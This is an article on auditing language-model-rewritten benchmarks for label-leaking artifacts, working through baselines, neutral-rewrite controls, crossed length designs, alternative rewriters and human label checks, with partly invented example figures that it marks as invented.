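| Model signatures (Sun and colleagues) | Five chat models answered the same prompts | No | No target feature; the label is the author | Answer only, which is the whole task here | 97% (guessing: 20%) |
| HaluEval, question answering | ChatGPT invented the wrong answers | No | No target feature, but length does | Length rule, from the figures of Friel and Sanyal | 92.5% (guessing: 50%) |
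| SugarCrepe (Hsieh and colleagues) | ChatGPT altered true captions | No, only the false caption | No target feature, but length does when ChatGPT adds something | Captions without the image | 50% for the grammar model used in filtering, 82% for a later caption model (guessing: 50%) |
| JudgeBiasBench, surface features (Zhou and colleagues) | Gemini 2.0 Flash edited ranked answers | Yes, in opposite directions | Yes, it is always on the worse answer | None reported | Picking the answer without the feature should nearly always be right |
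| RM-Bench (Liu and colleagues) | GPT-4o put each answer into three styles | Yes, in the same way | Not over the whole grid | None reported | Style alone scores 50% by design |
| RATE (Reber and colleagues) | GPT-4o rewrote each answer twice | Yes, it compares two rewrites of one answer | No label | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| HealthBench rubrics (Bagaria and colleagues) | Physicians wrote the criteria | No | No target feature | Rubric only | 80% to 88% balanced accuracy (guessing: 50%), partly because some criteria are harder to meet |

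In SNLI, HaluEval, SugarCrepe and JudgeBiasBench, someone chose the label first and then a person or a model wrote text to fit it, which is how a writer's habits come to match the labels. RM-Bench's maths and code answers avoid this problem because GPT-4o answered freely and the label came afterwards.

### Training data, test data and untrained judges

A system trained on data that contains an artifact learns to rely on it, while an artifact in test data makes a score hard to interpret. Brown and colleagues call these training failures and evaluation failures. Having both is worse than having either alone, because a test set made in the same way as the training data gives higher scores to systems that rely on the artifact.

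Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's own templates. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. Much of what it had learned was evidently about the questions. For example, more than half of the counting questions have the answer 2.

A judge that was never given the labels can't have learned such patterns, but its existing biases can still affect its score. An auditor can therefore run a partial-input baseline in two ways, both without the question. Prompting a model measures the effect of its existing knowledge and biases, while training it on part of the test set measures what a system could learn.

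Testing a model without the images can give different results before and after training it on the benchmark's other questions. Before such training, Qwen2-7B gave the right option an average probability of 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2% on MMStar, whose builders had already removed questions that models could answer without images. Training on the other questions in each test set raised the average by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar. On MMMU, which requires specialist knowledge, training didn't raise it, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images, probably using information from its original training.

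The same artifact can raise one judge's score and lower another's. If the worse answer is longer, for example, a judge that favors short answers scores higher and one that favors long answers scores lower. Wrong labels also make judges look more alike than they are, because they lower good judges' scores the most and, on average, don't change the score of a judge that guesses.

### Published advice

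In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from 2018 to 2024 and turned their findings into checklists. They advise builders to check the quality of every item, especially generated ones, and to control for unrelated abilities that affect the score. They also advise builders who adapt an older dataset to report how models score on both versions. Language models had generated at least some of the items in 31.2% of the benchmarks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

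Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, propose an order for testing guards, which are models that approve or block an AI agent's actions. An auditor first checks whether a simple cue predicts the labels, then whether the guard's decisions correlate with the cue, and finally whether changing only the cue changes the decisions. The paper treats each positive result as a reason to run the next test rather than as a conclusion.

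One of their results shows why the last test is needed. GPT-5.6 Luna blocked safe actions 10.5 points more often when the record contained a certain tag around outside content, which alone would have suggested a shortcut. But when they reworded the tag, the model's blocking rate didn't change on average. This rules out only the tag's wording as the cause, because the new tag still marked the content as coming from outside.

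Neither set of advice is specific to benchmarks rewritten by a language model. The audit below combines both sets with controls from the eight cases.

### Step 1: baselines without the question

Take an invented benchmark for length bias, with 1,000 pairs of answers that people have ranked. A language model has rewritten both answers in each pair. It kept the better one at about its original length and made the worse one about 50% longer without adding information. **All figures for this benchmark are invented.**

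The auditor starts with three crude systems and runs them on the original pairs as well as the rewritten ones.

| Baseline | Original pairs | Benchmark pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the shorter answer | 45% | 97% |
| Classifier that sees one answer | 56% | 72% |
| Classifier that sees both answers but not the question | 61% | 98% |

The original pairs already leak the label a little, partly because people had slightly preferred longer answers, so only the change between the columns comes from the rewriting. The classifier that is given only one answer does much worse than the length rule because some questions need longer answers than others.

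The length leak is so strong that it could hide other leaks. To look for them, the auditor can give the third classifier only the first 40 words of each answer. If the classifier then scores 60% on the original pairs and 74% on the benchmark pairs, the lengthening has also left traces in the wording.

It helps to test the parts of an answer separately. *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs* (2026) warns that a classifier trained on a long combined text can miss a shortcut confined to one part. In this benchmark, the rewriter might end its longer answers with a summary, which a classifier would detect most easily from the last sentence alone.

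All this takes very little computing time. Brown and colleagues needed about 36 minutes on one GPU to train and test a language model on 5,130 questions in five rounds, each time holding out a different fifth. A simpler classifier based on hand-picked features took seconds on an ordinary processor.

The main risk is splitting the data incorrectly. When Brown and colleagues kept all the questions about a scene in the same fifth of the data, the simpler classifier's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0% to 38.8%, because it could no longer learn about a scene from one question and use that on another. They also suggest checking for hidden leaks in the classifier's own features by shuffling the labels of the held-out items, which should leave every feature unchanged.

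A low score means only that these classifiers found no cues. A stronger classifier might find some, and none of these can detect a cue that involves the question, such as a habit of restating it at the start of longer answers.

### Step 2: a neutral rewrite of both answers

The auditor now tests a judge and adds a control, in which the same rewriter rewords both original answers with instructions to keep their content, tone and length.

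| Version | Better answer | Worse answer | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | As written | As written | 80% |
| Neutral rewrite | Reworded | Reworded | 74% |
| Benchmark | Reworded | Reworded and lengthened | 65% |

The total loss divides into two parts:

80 − 65 = (80 − 74) + (74 − 65) = 6 + 9

Without the control, the builder would blame all 15 points on length bias, when 6 of them come from rewriting. The rewriter may have corrected small mistakes in the worse answers or blurred what made the better ones better. If so, those 6 points aren't evidence of bias in the judge, because the two answers have become closer in quality.

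These differences need error margins. If b verdicts change from right to wrong and c change from wrong to right among n pairs, the approximate 95% margin for the change in accuracy is

± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose that, across 1,000 pairs, the neutral rewrite turns 110 right verdicts into wrong ones and 50 wrong verdicts into right ones. Accuracy then falls by 6 percentage points, plus or minus 2.5. With only 100 pairs and the same proportions, the margin would be nearly 8 points, and the auditor couldn't tell whether rewriting had any effect.

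Counting verdict changes in both directions also guards against mistaking inconsistency for bias. Zhou and colleagues report that, across all twelve biases in JudgeBiasBench, the perturbations turned 384 of Claude-3.7-Sonnet's right verdicts into wrong ones. The perturbations also turned 291 wrong verdicts into right ones, so the model's accuracy fell by only about two points, although its Bias Sensitivity Rate was 10.2%.

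Some published tests already contain most of what a neutral control needs. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) tests whether a judge gives a paraphrased answer the same score as the original, and separately tests longer and shorter versions. The change in score after paraphrasing could serve as the baseline for the change after lengthening.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* makes two opposite variants of each answer. When it uses model rewrites to introduce a bias, comparing the two variants with each other would remove some of the effect of rewriting.

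Demirkiran and Ernstberger did subtract the effect of a control edit. Rewording the tag lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's blocking rate by 8.3 points, and a placebo edit that changed only the spacing of the record lowered it by 1.6. The new wording therefore accounted for 6.8 points (the figures are rounded). They sent the original, reworded and placebo versions in random order, three times each, so that they wouldn't mistake drift over time or random variation for an effect.

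Rewriting is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, using GPT-4o at 2024 prices. At that rate, rewording the 2,000 answers here once would cost about $2.40 if they were as long as the reviews. Running the judges again will usually cost more.

The remaining 9 points combine the effect of length with any preference the judge has for the rewriter's prose, since a lengthened answer contains more of that prose than a reworded one. The control can also fail if the rewriter doesn't follow its instructions, so the auditor should compare word counts before and after rewriting.

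### Step 3: length on the better answer as well

So far, the rewriter has always lengthened the worse answer. In a crossed design, the auditor adds a second version of every pair, in which the rewriter lengthens the better answer and only rewords the worse one. Picking the shorter answer is then right in one version and wrong in the other, so this rule scores about 50% overall.

Three judges take both versions. Length doesn't affect the first judge's choices. The second, which is the judge from step 2, favors longer answers. The third has learned to favor shorter ones, perhaps from training data in which the worse answer was always the longer one.

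| Judge | Better answer is longer | Worse answer is longer | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to length | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Likes length | 88% | 65% | 76.5% | +23 |
| Avoids length | 66% | 90% | 78% | −24 |

A benchmark with only the second condition would rank the judge that favors shorter answers as the most robust of the three, at 90%, even though length affects its verdicts about as much as those of the judge that favors longer answers. That judge would do badly on questions where the better answer needs more explanation, and a chat model trained with it as the reward model would learn to leave things out.

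The indifferent judge has the highest average and the smallest difference. An auditor should report both conditions as well as the average, because the averages are close and don't show that the other two judges make opposite mistakes.

Something similar happens with real reward models. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, SOLAR-10.7B beats the 2024 Skywork model by 23 points, but when the styles match, Skywork is 7 points better. Someone who looked only at the hard part would choose the model that is worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

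New tests still leave out the other condition, including the formatting test that Yin and colleagues published in October 2026.

The second condition needs another set of rewrites and twice as many calls to each judge. Its labels also need their own check, because lengthening the better answer may make the label wrong if that answer was better partly because it was brief.

Crossing balances only the feature that the auditor crosses. If the worse answers originally came from a weaker model that often opened with "Certainly", they will tend to keep that opening in both conditions, and a trained judge could use it. The auditor should run the baselines from step 1 again on the crossed pairs, keeping both versions of a pair in the same fifth. If a classifier still scores well above 61%, the new design hasn't removed every leak that the rewriting added.

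### Step 4: a second rewriter and a fixed rule

The 23-point difference might depend on the rewriter. To find out, the auditor has a different language model regenerate both conditions and also writes a program that lengthens answers by a rule. The table shows the results for the judge that is biased toward longer answers.

| Text lengthened by | Better answer is longer | Worse answer is longer | Difference |
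|---|---|---|---|
| First language model | 88% | 65% | 23 |
| Second language model | 85% | 69% | 16 |
| Program that repeats sentences | 77% | 69% | 8 |

All three differences are in the same direction, so the judge probably favors length. The size of this effect is less certain, because the first model's style may account for some of the 23 points, or its additions may have been more convincing.

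The program can't add a language model's style, but it pads answers with repeated sentences, as *BabelJudge* also does, and the repetition is a visible flaw. A judge could score longer answers higher and still mark down repetition, so 8 points may be too low. The range from 8 to 23 is more informative than any single figure.

The second rewriter should come from a different model family. Sun and colleagues found that closely related models are harder to tell apart, so two of them may leave similar traces. Even unrelated models make some of the same changes, such as correcting spelling, so agreement between them can't rule out an effect of those changes.

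Zhou and colleagues used a second model to check labels. GPT-4o had both written and filtered their extra training answers, so they had a Qwen model repeat the filtering. The two models agreed on 83.7% of the items, which Zhou and colleagues take as evidence that the choice of filter matters little. But GPT-4o had rejected only 11.9% of the items. If Qwen rejected the same share at random, the two would agree on

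0.881² + 0.119² = 79%

of them. The observed agreement isn't much higher, so it says little about whether the two filters reject the same items.

Perturbing examples with a fixed rule takes almost no compute, but it doesn't guarantee that the labels stay correct. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* assumes that they do and acknowledges that nobody checked this item by item.

### Step 5: reading a sample

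Someone should read about 20 pairs before the other steps, because a fault like the one in Ballı's Turkish dataset would make the rest of the audit pointless. The later reading is for estimating how many labels are wrong.

The auditor draws 100 pairs at random from each condition. Two readers who can't see the labels decide which answer is better, then look up the facts where necessary. Suppose they find that 6 of the 100 pairs in which the worse answer is longer have the wrong label. The true share of wrong labels in that condition is then probably between 3% and 12%. If it is 6%, a perfect judge would score 94%, and small differences between judges scoring near that level are weak evidence that one is better.

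The readers should also record whether the edit worked, because an item with a failed edit doesn't test whether a judge resists the bias. Two doctoral students checked this for the training data that Zhou and colleagues generated with GPT-4o. They found that GPT-4o had added the intended feature in 87 of 100 items overall, but in only 12 of 15 for length and 10 of 14 for concrete detail.

This step takes the most work. At three minutes a pair, 200 pairs would take each reader ten hours, and specialised questions need readers who know the subject. Readers are also poor at finding signatures.

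The auditor can look for more broken items by reading pairs where several strong judges disagree with the label. Those pairs shouldn't count towards the estimate, since they will contain more errors than a random sample.

### Choices that can change the result

An auditor has to choose a classifier, a way of splitting the data, a rewriter and a prompt. The auditor can make almost any benchmark look bad by trying many combinations and reporting the most striking one, or make it look clean by stopping after one weak classifier. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes five kinds of failure from its own audit of five safety benchmarks. The paper is a single case study with two models and 200 items, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

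Brown and colleagues also found that their results depended on the set-up. On CV-Bench, a test of visual understanding, the gain from training without images varied between about 13 and 18 points when they repeated the procedure or split the data differently. An auditor can limit this problem by choosing the main tests in advance and publishing every result, including those from baselines that showed no artifacts.

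### When an artifact is harmless

A good judge should notice some cues, such as a refusal of a harmful request or, to some extent, the length of an answer in a test for hallucinations. Such a cue becomes a problem when it is much stronger in the benchmark than in ordinary use, as length is in HaluEval.

A leak in the original pairs also barely distorts a comparison between two versions of the same pair. In the invented benchmark, the third classifier scored 61% before any rewriting. Whatever it detected was present in both conditions of step 3, so it can't by itself explain the 23-point difference between them.

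If an artifact lowers every judge's score by the same number of points, the scores are too low but the ranking is still correct. The auditor would have to check that the effect is equal, because the judges in step 3 responded to the same artifact in opposite ways.

An artifact that is harmless at first can also do damage later. Once the builder publishes the pairs with their labels, other developers can train judges on them, and those judges may learn the rewriter's signature. Keeping some pairs private won't help if the same rewriter made them with the same instructions, because they will carry the same signature.
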